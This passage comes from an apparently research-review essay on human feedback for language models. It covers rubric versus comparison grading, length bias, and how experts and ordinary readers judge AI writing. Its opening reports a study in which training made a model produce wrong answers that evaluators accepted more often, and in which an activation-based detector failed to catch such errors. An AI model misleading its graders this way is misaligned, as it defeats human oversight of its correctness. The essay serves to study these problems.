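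Another experiment suggests that the training signal, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the model misleading. When the researchers rewarded only answers that were actually correct, correctness improved and the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose much less.

Three minutes is far less time than most people would need to read the passages, which average about 5,000 tokens and would take around 15 minutes. People can get these questions right, since the answer key comes from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. But at 15 minutes each, a group would need 45 to 75 minutes of labor per question instead of three.

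The experiment gives two reasons to doubt that more time would be enough. Programming evaluators, who had 10 minutes, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs but still accepted more of the wrong ones. The second reading model was based on judgments from people with no time limit, yet evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 points with that model, compared with 23.5 points with the one based on Chatbot Arena. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit on the same questions, so they can't say how many more errors evaluators would catch with an extra 10 minutes.

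The models in this study were small, with about seven billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so graders have fewer to miss. But the obvious mistakes probably disappear first, so the remaining ones should be harder to catch. The study can't establish which effect is larger in current models.

### Help from AI tools

If checking takes people too long, a model could do some of it. WebGPT was an early version of this, in which the model collected the evidence that graders used. The drawback was that the same model also wrote the answer. Nakano and colleagues suggested having models look for evidence both for and against a claim, so that graders would also see what the answer had left out, but they did not test this.

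Other researchers have tried to help graders by having models criticize answers, write test cases or debate each other in front of a human judge. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work did not test whether these methods worked on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones graders need help with.

Wen and colleagues also tested a different kind of tool, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. An earlier version had scored 99.3%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%, when tested on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Even an improved version did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own model. A tool that catches errors a model was deliberately trained to make may therefore miss errors that arise from ordinary training.

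AI assistance also conflicts with the bans on AI tools that NVIDIA's vendors enforce. The bans keep the labels based on human judgment, but they also prevent graders from using the fastest way to find suspicious claims. As a compromise, a model could point out claims and sources while the grader makes the judgment. The grader would then spend time on false alarms, and when a criticism is too technical to check, they would have to choose between trusting the model that wrote the response and the model that criticized it.

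### When the model knows more than the grader

Some errors, most clearly omissions, would get past even patient graders with good tools. A grader can look up a claim in the answer, but if an answer about a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction that the grader has never heard of, there is no suspicious claim to look up, so the answer looks complete and gets full marks.

A correct answer can also lose points if the grader holds a common misconception and takes the answer for an error. Searching helps only if graders doubt their own view, and the HelpSteer3 guidelines limit them to public sources without a paywall, which may not include the latest research on a technical question. A model trained on such labels would learn to repeat what graders already believe.

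Developers may not notice any of this, because they often check a model by reading some of its answers, and Wen and colleagues warn that a convincing wrong answer can fool them too.

This problem is easiest to avoid where a computer can check the answer. A developer can run a program against a full set of tests, as Wen and colleagues did when they rewarded true correctness, and can often check mathematical answers in a similar way. Wang and colleagues note that developers already train on automatic checks like these but still need human feedback where answers are hard to verify. An essay on the causes of a war contains dozens of factual claims and has no test suite, so its correctness score still depends on what the grader knows and has time to look up.

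## Rubric scores compared with overall judgments of the same texts

A lawyer can compare two briefs by scoring each against a checklist, or by reading both and judging which is better overall. To find out which method works better, researchers need an independent way to know which brief is better. Court results don't provide one, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem. They produced legal answers meant to differ in quality, had lawyers judge them both with rubrics and overall, and checked which method recovered the intended order.

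### The JudgmentBench experiment

The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. They represent work at large American law firms, such as rewriting an indemnification clause to favor the client. Each task had its own checklist of two to 26 items, which legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Some items awarded points, and others deducted them for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material.

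Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers, with instructions to make each one "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six traits: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. Each answer had the same target level for all six traits. The researchers generated 50 versions of each answer at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

The graders were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. Eleven volunteered through their firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited and paid the other 40. On each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level and either scored all three against the checklist or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Lawyers alternated between the methods but never used both on the same task. In HelpSteer2, by contrast, graders compared answers they had just rated.

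The experiment produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons:

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks where "excellent" beat "intermediate" after pooling | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Comparisons were more accurate than scores on both measures, by more than chance could easily explain. They were also faster. Each method required three evaluations per task, so a typical lawyer needed about six minutes to compare three answers and 14 to score them.

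### Why the two measures differ so much in size

The gap between the methods is very large in the table's first row and modest in the second, although both rows describe the same judgments.

The win rate is the share of individual judgments in which a lawyer preferred the higher-level answer or gave it more points, with tied scores counting as half. For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues first combined all the lawyers' comparisons for each task using the Bradley-Terry model, or averaged all their rubric scores, to get a single order of the three levels. They then measured how well that order matched the intended one.

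Part of the difference comes from the scales, because guessing gives a win rate of 50% but a correlation of 0. Rescaling the win rates so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect gives 0.34 and 0.08.

Pooling accounts for the rest. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 lawyers each independently chose the intended answer 66.9% of the time, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons put 82 of 90 pairs of levels (91%) in the intended order. At a win rate of 54.2%, a majority of 17 would be right only about 64% of the time, and the pooled rubric scores put 57% of pairs in the intended order.

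Exam graders show the same effect. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grade was 0.58, where 1 means perfectly consistent, and averaging all 17 grades raised it to 0.96.

Pooling scores from many graders doesn't correct an error they all share. If a checklist omits the quality that makes one answer better, a hundred lawyers could apply it correctly and none of their scores would reflect that quality.

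The win rate is the more relevant figure for preference data, because a label usually rests on one to five people's judgments. At these win rates, a majority of three lawyers would choose the intended answer 74% of the time using comparisons and 56% using rubric scores. That is still a large difference, but a correlation of 0.908 makes such labels seem more accurate than they would be. The researchers did not train any models on either kind of judgment, so the effect on training is unknown.

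### How much of the advantage was length

In 99.3% of the comparisons, the higher-level answer was also the longer one, so a lawyer could have recovered the intended order almost perfectly by always choosing the longer answer. "Excellent" answers were typically twice as long as "intermediate" ones.

The timings make this a serious concern. The published differences in length imply that the answers ran from very roughly 1,000 words at the lowest level to 2,000 at the highest. Most people would need close to 20 minutes to read three of them in full, but the lawyers typically spent about six, so many must have skimmed. Lawyers using the checklist probably skimmed too, but they had a list of what to look for.

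To measure the effect of length, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept the "excellent" answer and had Claude write a new lower-level answer, which was longer than the "excellent" one by as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the "excellent" answer had 2,000 words and the old lower-level answer had 1,000, the new one would have about 3,000. The lawyers chose the "excellent" answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

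The researchers estimated the role of length with a simple model. It assumes that being longer helps the "excellent" answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes:

- before = 50% + Q + L
- after = 50% + Q − L

Here L is the part of the advantage associated with length, and Q is the rest. Solving the two equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few lawyers, and the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

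If the same share applied to all 1,530 comparisons, the win rate at equal length would be about 56%, compared with 54.2% for rubric scores. This estimate is rough, partly because length may have helped the rubric scores too, since a longer answer has more chances to include a point on the checklist. But it suggests that most of the comparisons' advantage in accuracy could disappear if the answers were equally long.

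A preference associated with length isn't necessarily a bias, since an answer with three times as many words may contain more useful analysis. There is also some evidence that the lawyers weren't simply rewarding length. In the original comparisons, they chose the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. They may still have favored the longer answer regardless of how much longer it was, or they may have been responding to something else.

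### What the checklists could detect

Length doesn't explain why the rubric scores did so badly. To investigate, Yang and colleagues compared the points that answers at different levels received on each checklist item. About three-quarters of these comparisons were ties, and the rest only slightly favored the higher level. For example, an "excellent" answer received more points on an item than an "intermediate" one 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time.

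The lawyers' total scores covered the whole available range, so easy checklists don't explain the ties. When the researchers removed deductions, the share of tasks in which the pooled scores placed "excellent" above "intermediate" rose from 57% to 63%, so deductions weren't the main problem either.

Another possibility is that the checklists measured different traits from the six that Claude had varied. The researchers found that 67 of the 84 items they examined from five checklists (80%) matched one of the six traits, but mostly completeness. For example, if a checklist item gives credit for mentioning a termination clause, a memo that only names the clause scores the same on that item as one that works out its consequences for the client. A large difference in analytical depth might therefore not change the score.

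The gap may reflect a weakness of these particular checklists, and better ones might close it. Their performance varied a lot by subject. The rank correlation for rubric scores was 0.429 on litigation tasks but −0.094 on transactional tasks, slightly worse than a random order. Comparisons did well on both kinds of task.

Rubrics written by experts are not necessarily good. In an experiment from *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), five experts compared rubrics for 25 research questions they had chosen themselves. Rubrics written by people won only 28% of their comparisons with other rubrics, while those made by merging points from several research reports won 70%. However, the rubrics that experts prefer may not produce more accurate scores.

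Rubrics can also bring scores closer to people's overall verdicts. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested a reward model on 2,000 pairs of sets of search results, after people had chosen the better set in each pair. The model agreed with them 68.7% of the time without a rubric and 79.3% with one. Rubric items that penalized faults helped most, and removing them lowered agreement by 6.5 percentage points. But the people had chosen using listed criteria, such as how current and authoritative the results needed to be, and a rubric can much more easily reproduce verdicts based on criteria similar to its own. The JudgmentBench lawyers had no such list when they compared answers.

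### Whether the intended order was the right one

All of these results depend on the assumption that the "excellent" answers were better. Yang and colleagues had some evidence for this. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, and GPT-5.4 preferred the higher of two neighboring levels 69% of the time for the upper pair and 67% for the lower pair. However, GPT-5.4 made these choices by comparing answers, so the check shared any weakness that comparisons have, including a preference for length, even though the prompt told the model not to reward verbosity.

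GPT-5.4 also scored the answers against the checklists. The average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3 across the three levels, but its deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0, so the net scores barely changed, at 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. If the longer answers really contained more errors and irrelevant material, they did not deserve higher checklist scores.

Lawyers with 20 or more years of practice chose the higher-level answer in 55.7% of comparisons, compared with about 74% for those with seven years or fewer. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, if the intended order reflected what good lawyers value, the most experienced lawyers should have agreed with it most often, but they may have wanted a shorter memo.

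### Explanations from educational research

Schools and universities have faced the same choice for much longer, because they can mark essays with a rubric or rank them by comparing pairs. Yang and colleagues use research on these two methods to interpret their findings.

The main argument for rubrics is consistency, because limiting what graders may consider leaves them less to disagree about. The researchers cite a 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby on the reliability of scoring rubrics. Nagl reports that the benefit is greatest when the rubric has separate criteria, addresses a specific task and comes with examples or training. Without a point scheme, grades for the same text can vary widely. On a German mock law exam, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts, and all of them had the model solution. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average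 of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

Rubrics reduce such differences but don't eliminate them, because some graders are stricter than others and people interpret the same criterion differently. Graders may also respond to things other than quality. Nagl notes that law exam grades rise with length, legal jargon and legible handwriting.

In a 2009 paper that Yang and colleagues cite, the education researcher D. Royce Sadler questioned the use of criteria fixed in advance. A rubric's author has to list the important qualities before seeing the work. An experienced grader may recognize a strength that the author did not foresee, or one that is hard to put into words, and have nowhere to record it. According to Nagl, German exam law addresses a version of this problem by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model answer.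 A checklist built around one expected solution would make that mistake more likely.

The argument for comparisons starts from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 observation that people are more reliable at telling two things apart than at giving one thing an absolute value. Alastair Pollitt developed this idea into a method for grading exams, described in a 2012 paper. Examiners repeatedly choose the better of two scripts instead of scoring each one on criteria such as structure, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking.

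Rubric scores are also subject to halo effects, in which a grader's overall impression influences the scores on separate criteria. A grader who likes an answer's confident tone may score it higher for completeness too. The scores then look like several independent judgments but mostly reflect a single one. The crowdworkers who reported factual errors in answers to the wrong prompt probably showed this effect. It is hard to identify in ordinary data because a good answer is often both clear and complete.

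Comparisons have no separate scores for a halo to distort. But if the impression comes from something superficial, it can decide the whole verdict.

Yang and colleagues can't tell whether their lawyers did better with comparisons because comparing is easier or because the checklists left out important qualities. All eight language models they tested also recovered the intended order better by comparing than by using the checklists. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, had a win rate of 89.0% with comparisons and 46.5% with checklists. Long forms would not have tired or bored the models, so the checklists themselves are probably part of the problem.

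Nagl accepts that comparisons did better in this experiment but still recommends rubrics as the default for legal exams. With a rubric, a student can check and dispute the decision on each criterion, but gets no reasons from a verdict that another script was better. Preference data has this advantage only if the developer keeps the separate scores alongside the preference label.

### Ratings and comparisons without a rubric

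If comparing is easier in itself, it should help even graders who have no checklist. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They had 33 computer science graduate students judge 720 pairs of answers sampled from a public Anthropic dataset. The students rated individual answers from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same answers in pairs. The students had an hour of training, but the researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

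The researchers found no evidence that comparisons produced better data:

| Agreement between two graders | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the score or strength of preference | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same verdict on which answer was better, or no preference | 54% | 59% |
| Weighted kappa on that verdict | 0.38 | 0.40 |

For ratings, the last two rows use the verdict implied by the two scores. Comparisons did slightly better on these rows, and ratings did better on the first row.

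This study measured agreement, not accuracy, because nobody knew which answers were better. It also used short chatbot answers, and the advantage of comparing might be larger for long legal documents. Still, the study is evidence against the idea that comparisons are always easier to make consistently, and it makes document length and the content of the checklists more likely explanations for the JudgmentBench result.

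The two formats also gave different labels, nearly as often as two different students did. A student's own ratings and comparisons led to the same verdict 60% of the time, compared with 59% for two students who both made comparisons. The difference in kappa was somewhat larger, 0.50 against 0.40.

Graders also mostly disagreed on different items in the two formats. The overlap between the answers that strongly divided them when rating and the pairs that divided them when comparing was only 0.25, where 1 would mean the same items in both. This is a problem for any consensus filter that treats ambiguity as a property of the prompt or answers, because a pair it removes after a comparison might have passed if the graders had used ratings.

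Dsouza and Kovatchev combined both formats, so that each pair had four judgments instead of two. Overall agreement stayed almost the same, and the pairs that graders had disagreed on still had no clear winner.

They also replaced the students with language models of up to eight billion parameters. Pairs of related models usually agreed closely, with a weighted kappa above 0.8, but the models' labels differed from the students' labels more than the students' labels differed between formats. These models were small and are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

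### Labeling facts and judging violations

A checklist splits a judgment into smaller questions and combines the answers by a formula. This assumes people answer the smaller questions the same way whether or not they are making the larger judgment. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Judging facts, judging norms* and found that it failed in four settings.

They wrote simple rules for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule banned three features. The meal rule, for example, included high sugar content. The researchers then recruited people online and split them into two groups:

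- One group saw no rule and marked whether each feature was present. The researchers counted a violation if a person marked any of the three.
- The other group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it and then selected the features that justified their verdict.

In each setting, 20 people from each group judged each of 2,000 images or texts. The group labeling facts produced more violations, although both methods should logically have produced the same verdicts. The average difference was under eight percentage points for clothing and comments, but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For meals, 37.8% of the items received significantly different labels from the two groups.

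One reason may be the formula, which counts an item as a violation if any feature is marked. If people wrongly mark each of three features 10% of the time and the errors are independent, about 27% of acceptable items will count as violations. A person judging the item as a whole might dismiss a doubtful feature.

The formula probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 features less often. The order of the questions could explain some of this, since a person who has just found no violation has little reason to select a feature that would justify one. But Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant change when they reversed the order in a smaller test. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their verdict might harm someone. The gap remained when the researchers told the first group the context, for example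 that the clothes were for an office.

The difference carried over into models trained on the labels. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's direct verdicts and predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels.

These people were enforcing rules, not choosing between chatbot answers. The finding applies more directly to checklists with deductions or essential criteria than to HelpSteer3, whose graders give an overall helpfulness rating without using a formula. A grader might mark "contains irrelevant material" because of one unnecessary sentence without thinking it made the answer worse. If the checklist deducts a point for it, the total will reflect a fault that the grader would have ignored in an overall judgment.

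The right set of labels depends on what a company wants to know. It should ask about a specific fact if it wants to know whether an answer contains that fact, but Balagopalan and colleagues recommend asking directly whether an answer is acceptable if that is what the company wants to know.

### Whether there is a stable judgment to recover

Ghafouri and colleagues question an assumption behind the experiments described so far, that a grader always has a judgment that a good method can recover. They draw on decades of psychology and survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people's answers to the same political questions changed greatly over time. Many people apparently had no settled opinion and answered because someone had asked.

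In other cases, people form a preference while answering, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Experiments from 1971 found that people may choose one option over another and then give the rejected option a higher numerical value. If graders do the same with model answers, the rating and the comparison reflect two different preferences, and neither is an inaccurate measure of a single true preference.

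Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. The researchers suggest that the second person saw the answer as balanced one time and evasive the other.

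The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had given the same answer clearly different scores. In 25, they judged that the person had no real preference, and in 14, that the person had formed one on the spot. These counts don't show how common either problem is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent cases. They also had to infer people's thinking from the content of the conversation, and a person who rates "Hello" 10 and then 100 may have misread the scale.

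In a different dataset, they report that removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100. Both figures need careful interpretation.

The dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). The raters scored users' requests rather than model answers, so the figures don't measure which answer is better. Li and colleagues also chose many borderline prompts, where a small change in ratings can reverse a majority, so the share of reversals would probably be lower for ordinary prompts.

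People with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points higher than those of the other half of the group. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount, or 6.6 points.

The 18.6% is harder to trace. In the detailed results, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five people per prompt and took the majority verdict. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine the two. Drawing from a random half would also change some verdicts, and without that comparison it is unclear how many changes are due to inconsistency.

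The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. But prompts on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are. One prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and another asks what personal details it keeps about its students. Their average ratings were 28 and 51, and the researchers expected the second to be higher. If both prompts fall under one theme, someone who notices this difference is scored as less consistent than someone who gives 50 to anything involving student records. The people with higher harm ratings may therefore have been reacting to the topic rather than reading more carefully.

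A more direct test supports the basic concern. The researchers found three pairs of prompts that they judged to differ only in wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Most people were fairly consistent, however, and 70.8% of the differences were 15 points or less.

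An unstable preference can still be useful for training. If someone chooses answer A three times out of four, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this as a weak preference, with a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the person weighs legitimate considerations differently each time. They object when the person had no preference at all, or when the choice depended on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. A company can't distinguish these cases from a single label, so it would have to show graders some items twice. The researchers estimate that a basic check would add 5% to 10% to the cost.

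A written rule could also make an unstable judgment repeatable. If a rubric told graders to reward neutrality about public figures, the person who gave the Kanye West answer 87 and then 54 would probably rate it highly both times. But that consistent rating would reflect the company's choice rather than a view the person already held.

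## Where contractors' labels and readers' judgments part

A rubric can make graders consistent without making them agree with the people who will read the answers. A direct test would need trained graders to judge a set of answers under the company's rubric, and readers who had asked the questions for their own purposes to judge the same answers without one. Researchers could then count how often the two groups picked different winners and see what the disputed answers had in common.

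Hardly any published study of chatbot answers does all of this, so most of the evidence is indirect. JudgmentBench compared checklist scores with overall judgments, but the same kind of lawyer gave both, on set tasks. Other studies compare experts with ordinary readers but give neither group a rubric, or compare datasets that differ in their prompts and answers as well as in the people judging them.

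Two small experiments test part of the question. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged the same 100 pairs of answers under rubrics written by people and rubrics generated by Gemini, and they struggled with the generated ones. Because the annotators and answers stayed the same, the rubrics probably caused the difficulty. But neither annotator judged without a rubric, so the experiment can't show which labels were closer to an ordinary reader's.

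*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether people prefer answers written with a rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the same prompts with and without one, and eight workers compared the results. Six of them preferred the rubric-guided answer at least 80% of the time. Another preferred it only 20% of the time, but spent a median of 20 seconds on pairs that take about a minute to read with care. The rubric's writers and the readers apparently wanted similar things, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than two matching sets of labels would be, because none of the workers graded with the rubric.

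### Literary prose

The clearest split in the evidence is between experts and ordinary readers of fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programs, wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

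In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The results for writing quality were:

| | Expert readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI excerpt, ordinary models | about 27% | about 57% |
| Chose the AI excerpt, fine-tuned model | 58% | 70% |
| Agreement (kappa), ordinary models | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Agreement (kappa), fine-tuned model | 0.67 | 0.12 |

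The percentages in the first row come from converting the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look more extreme. If p is the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt, the ratio works out as:

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the experts' odds ratio of 0.13 as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But that ratio is the square of the odds that an expert chose the AI excerpt, so experts chose the human excerpt about 2.8 times as often as the AI one. They still clearly disagreed with the general readers, who leaned toward the AI excerpts.

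Neither group had a rubric, so the split came from differences between the judges themselves. The reasons they gave suggest which group's preferences a rubric would match. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyzed explanations from the same 28 experts and 131 general readers. The general readers mostly wrote about flow, organization and clarity, and often praised an excerpt for being easier to follow. The experts wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax.

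The general readers' reasons closely resemble the coherence and clarity axis in NVIDIA's guidelines, so a grader applying those guidelines to these excerpts might well have sided with the general readers against the experts. This complicates the common complaint that rubrics make AI writing blander than readers want. However, people's stated reasons are an unreliable guide to why they chose, and nobody has tested how graders using the guidelines would judge these excerpts.

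The general readers didn't share much of a taste either, since their kappa was close to zero. Some may have read carelessly, but people also want different things from fiction. Experts also agree less on matters of taste. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation but 0.348 on the arts and 0.371 on daily life.

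The fine-tuning result gives some support to Sadler's point that some strengths are hard to put into words. The ordinary models received a written description of each author's style and 20 sample excerpts, and experts mostly rejected their work. Training on whole books, without any further description of what made the style good, reversed the experts' preference. But the fine-tuned model also received several hundred times as much text, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference came from the limits of written descriptions.

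Expert judgment is not a fixed standard either. A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and told them in which cases they had preferred AI writing. Many lost confidence in their ability to recognize good prose, and some began to define it by the writer's process and intention. The experts had trained in similar programs and were judging one another's work, so they may have shared a taste that other professionals lack.

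### Expert taste and popular votes

If experts and casual voters judge writing differently, a model that learns from experts should predict the casual voters' choices poorly. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited, treating the edited version as better. They tested it on four sets of expert-judged pairs and on writing-related votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena).

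The model picked the experts' choice in 67% to 99.8% of pairs, depending on the set, but matched only 51% of the arena votes. None of the other models tested reached 60% on those votes. The researchers suspect that the votes are noisier than the experts' choices. Noise is a better explanation than opposite tastes, because the score would have been well below 50% if voters had consistently disliked what experts liked.

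Another result from the same benchmark raises more doubt about rubrics. Skywork, a general-purpose reward model whose training data include HelpSteer2, scores 93% on RewardBench. But on pairs that set an award-winning author's original passage against a writing student's imitation, it picked the experts' choice only 34% of the time, less often than guessing would have. Its training labels came from several sources, so the failure can't be blamed entirely on NVIDIA's rubric, but the high RewardBench score clearly didn't mean that the model could judge literary quality.

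*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses the judgments of people reading for pleasure. It pairs stories from a Reddit forum where users write fiction in response to a prompt and readers upvote the stories they like. The winner in each pair had clearly more upvotes despite being posted later, so a head start can't explain its lead. Because longer stories won 65% of the pairs, the researchers removed pairs until long and short stories won equally often.

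They then read 50 pairs to see what distinguished the winners. Many winning stories had an unexpected twist or a good joke. In one, a tyrannical queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness. Losing stories often felt dry or confusing, but grammatical errors did not generally distinguish them from the winners. HelpSteer3's checkboxes record only faults in correctness and coherence, so a grader could reward a clever twist only through the overall judgment.

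Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, since people may vote for social reasons, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. Their preferences also predicted other people's only weakly. Fein and colleagues trained a reward model on the upvotes and used it to pick the best and worst of 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. Crowdworkers preferred the story the model ranked best only 57% of the time, and the one it ranked worst 41%.

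Standard criteria capture part of what people dislike in AI prose. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues interviewed experts about "slop", the popular term for low-quality AI text, and had annotators mark it in passages. The annotators' judgments were somewhat subjective but correlated with coherence and relevance, which many rubrics already cover. A rubric may therefore be more useful for identifying bad writing than excellent writing.

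### What different datasets reward

The most detailed comparison for everyday chat is *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which covers seven preference datasets. The researchers set aside questions with objectively correct answers and looked for the features that distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones on the remaining questions.

The researchers first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. A small neural network then learned to describe each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model gave the features names such as "refuses user's request". A regression then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred over another answer of the same length.

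Some of the largest or most revealing effects, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset | Who judged | Feature and effect on win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Complies with violent or illegal requests: −14 |
| PRISM | Recruited participants | Neutral, formal tone: +9 |
| Community Alignment | Recruited participants | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset: +17 |
| LMArena | Users voting on their own prompts | Headings, lists and bold text: +19 |
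| LMArena | Users voting on their own prompts | Refuses the request: −31 |
| Reddit | Users upvoting replies | Informal language or slang: +7 |

To compare the datasets directly, Movva and colleagues also had a language model mark the same features in each. Arena voters and Reddit users often had the opposite preferences from the recruited judges. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a strong advantage on LMArena but the biggest disadvantage in PRISM.

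This is probably the closest large-scale evidence on how graders and readers differ. The arena voters had chosen their own prompts, and the recruited judges knew they were taking part in a data-collection project. But the recruited judges in these three datasets did not work under guidelines comparable to NVIDIA's detailed ones, and the prompts and answers differed too. A joke may suit a question on Reddit but be wrong for a conversation about abortion, a topic PRISM's participants were encouraged to discuss. Some of the apparent conflict could come from applying the same sensible standard to different situations.

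These correlations can be misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability won 34 points less often, although 75% of the participants described themselves as politically center or left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the prompt, so participants were apparently rejecting irrelevant advice. A reward model trained on the labels could still learn to penalize the topic, even when people ask about it.

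Averages also hide differences between readers. Participants in Community Alignment strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs overall, but the researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A rubric that always rewards lists would match the majority's preference but produce the wrong label for nearly one reader in five.

### Arena votes with and without style control

LMArena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to its users' votes. Because those users favor long, heavily formatted answers, its operators introduced a version with "style control" in 2024. It adds a term for differences in style:

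P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(strength(A) − strength(B) + b × (style(A) − style(B)))

Style here covers length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages, each with its own weight b. The fit estimates these weights and each model's strength from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the formula attributes those wins to length, so a model gains less from writing long answers.

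After the change, two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. This means voters had partly rewarded presentation.

Style control can't determine how much presentation should count. A table may make a comparison of five phones much easier to use, but style control treats it the same way as pointless bold text. It may also remove credit for substance that tends to come with length, such as an additional relevant warning. A rubric at least lets a grader decide whether the table helped. But the graders' labels also favor length and formatting, so switching from votes to a rubric would not necessarily remove the preference.

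### Code

Programming offers a clear view of a different problem, which is that a grader is not the person who needs the answer. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, collected choices that developers had made between two AI answers. In two of the three settings the developers were working on their own files, and in the third they were asking for help in chat. The main comparison is with 13 model judges, but the researchers also had people from outside judge 30 examples in each setting. The majority of these annotators agreed with the developer as follows:

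| Setting | Agreement with the developer |
|---|---|
| Completing code in a file | 83.3% |
| Chat | 70.0% |
| Editing code on instruction | 66.7% |

These figures are rough because they come from only 30 examples, and the true rate for edits could be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. A gap of this kind still makes sense, because a developer knows the team's conventions and what the next part of the program will need, while an outsider sees only the surrounding code. Even an ideal rubric could not supply that knowledge, so some disagreement between contractors and users would probably remain.

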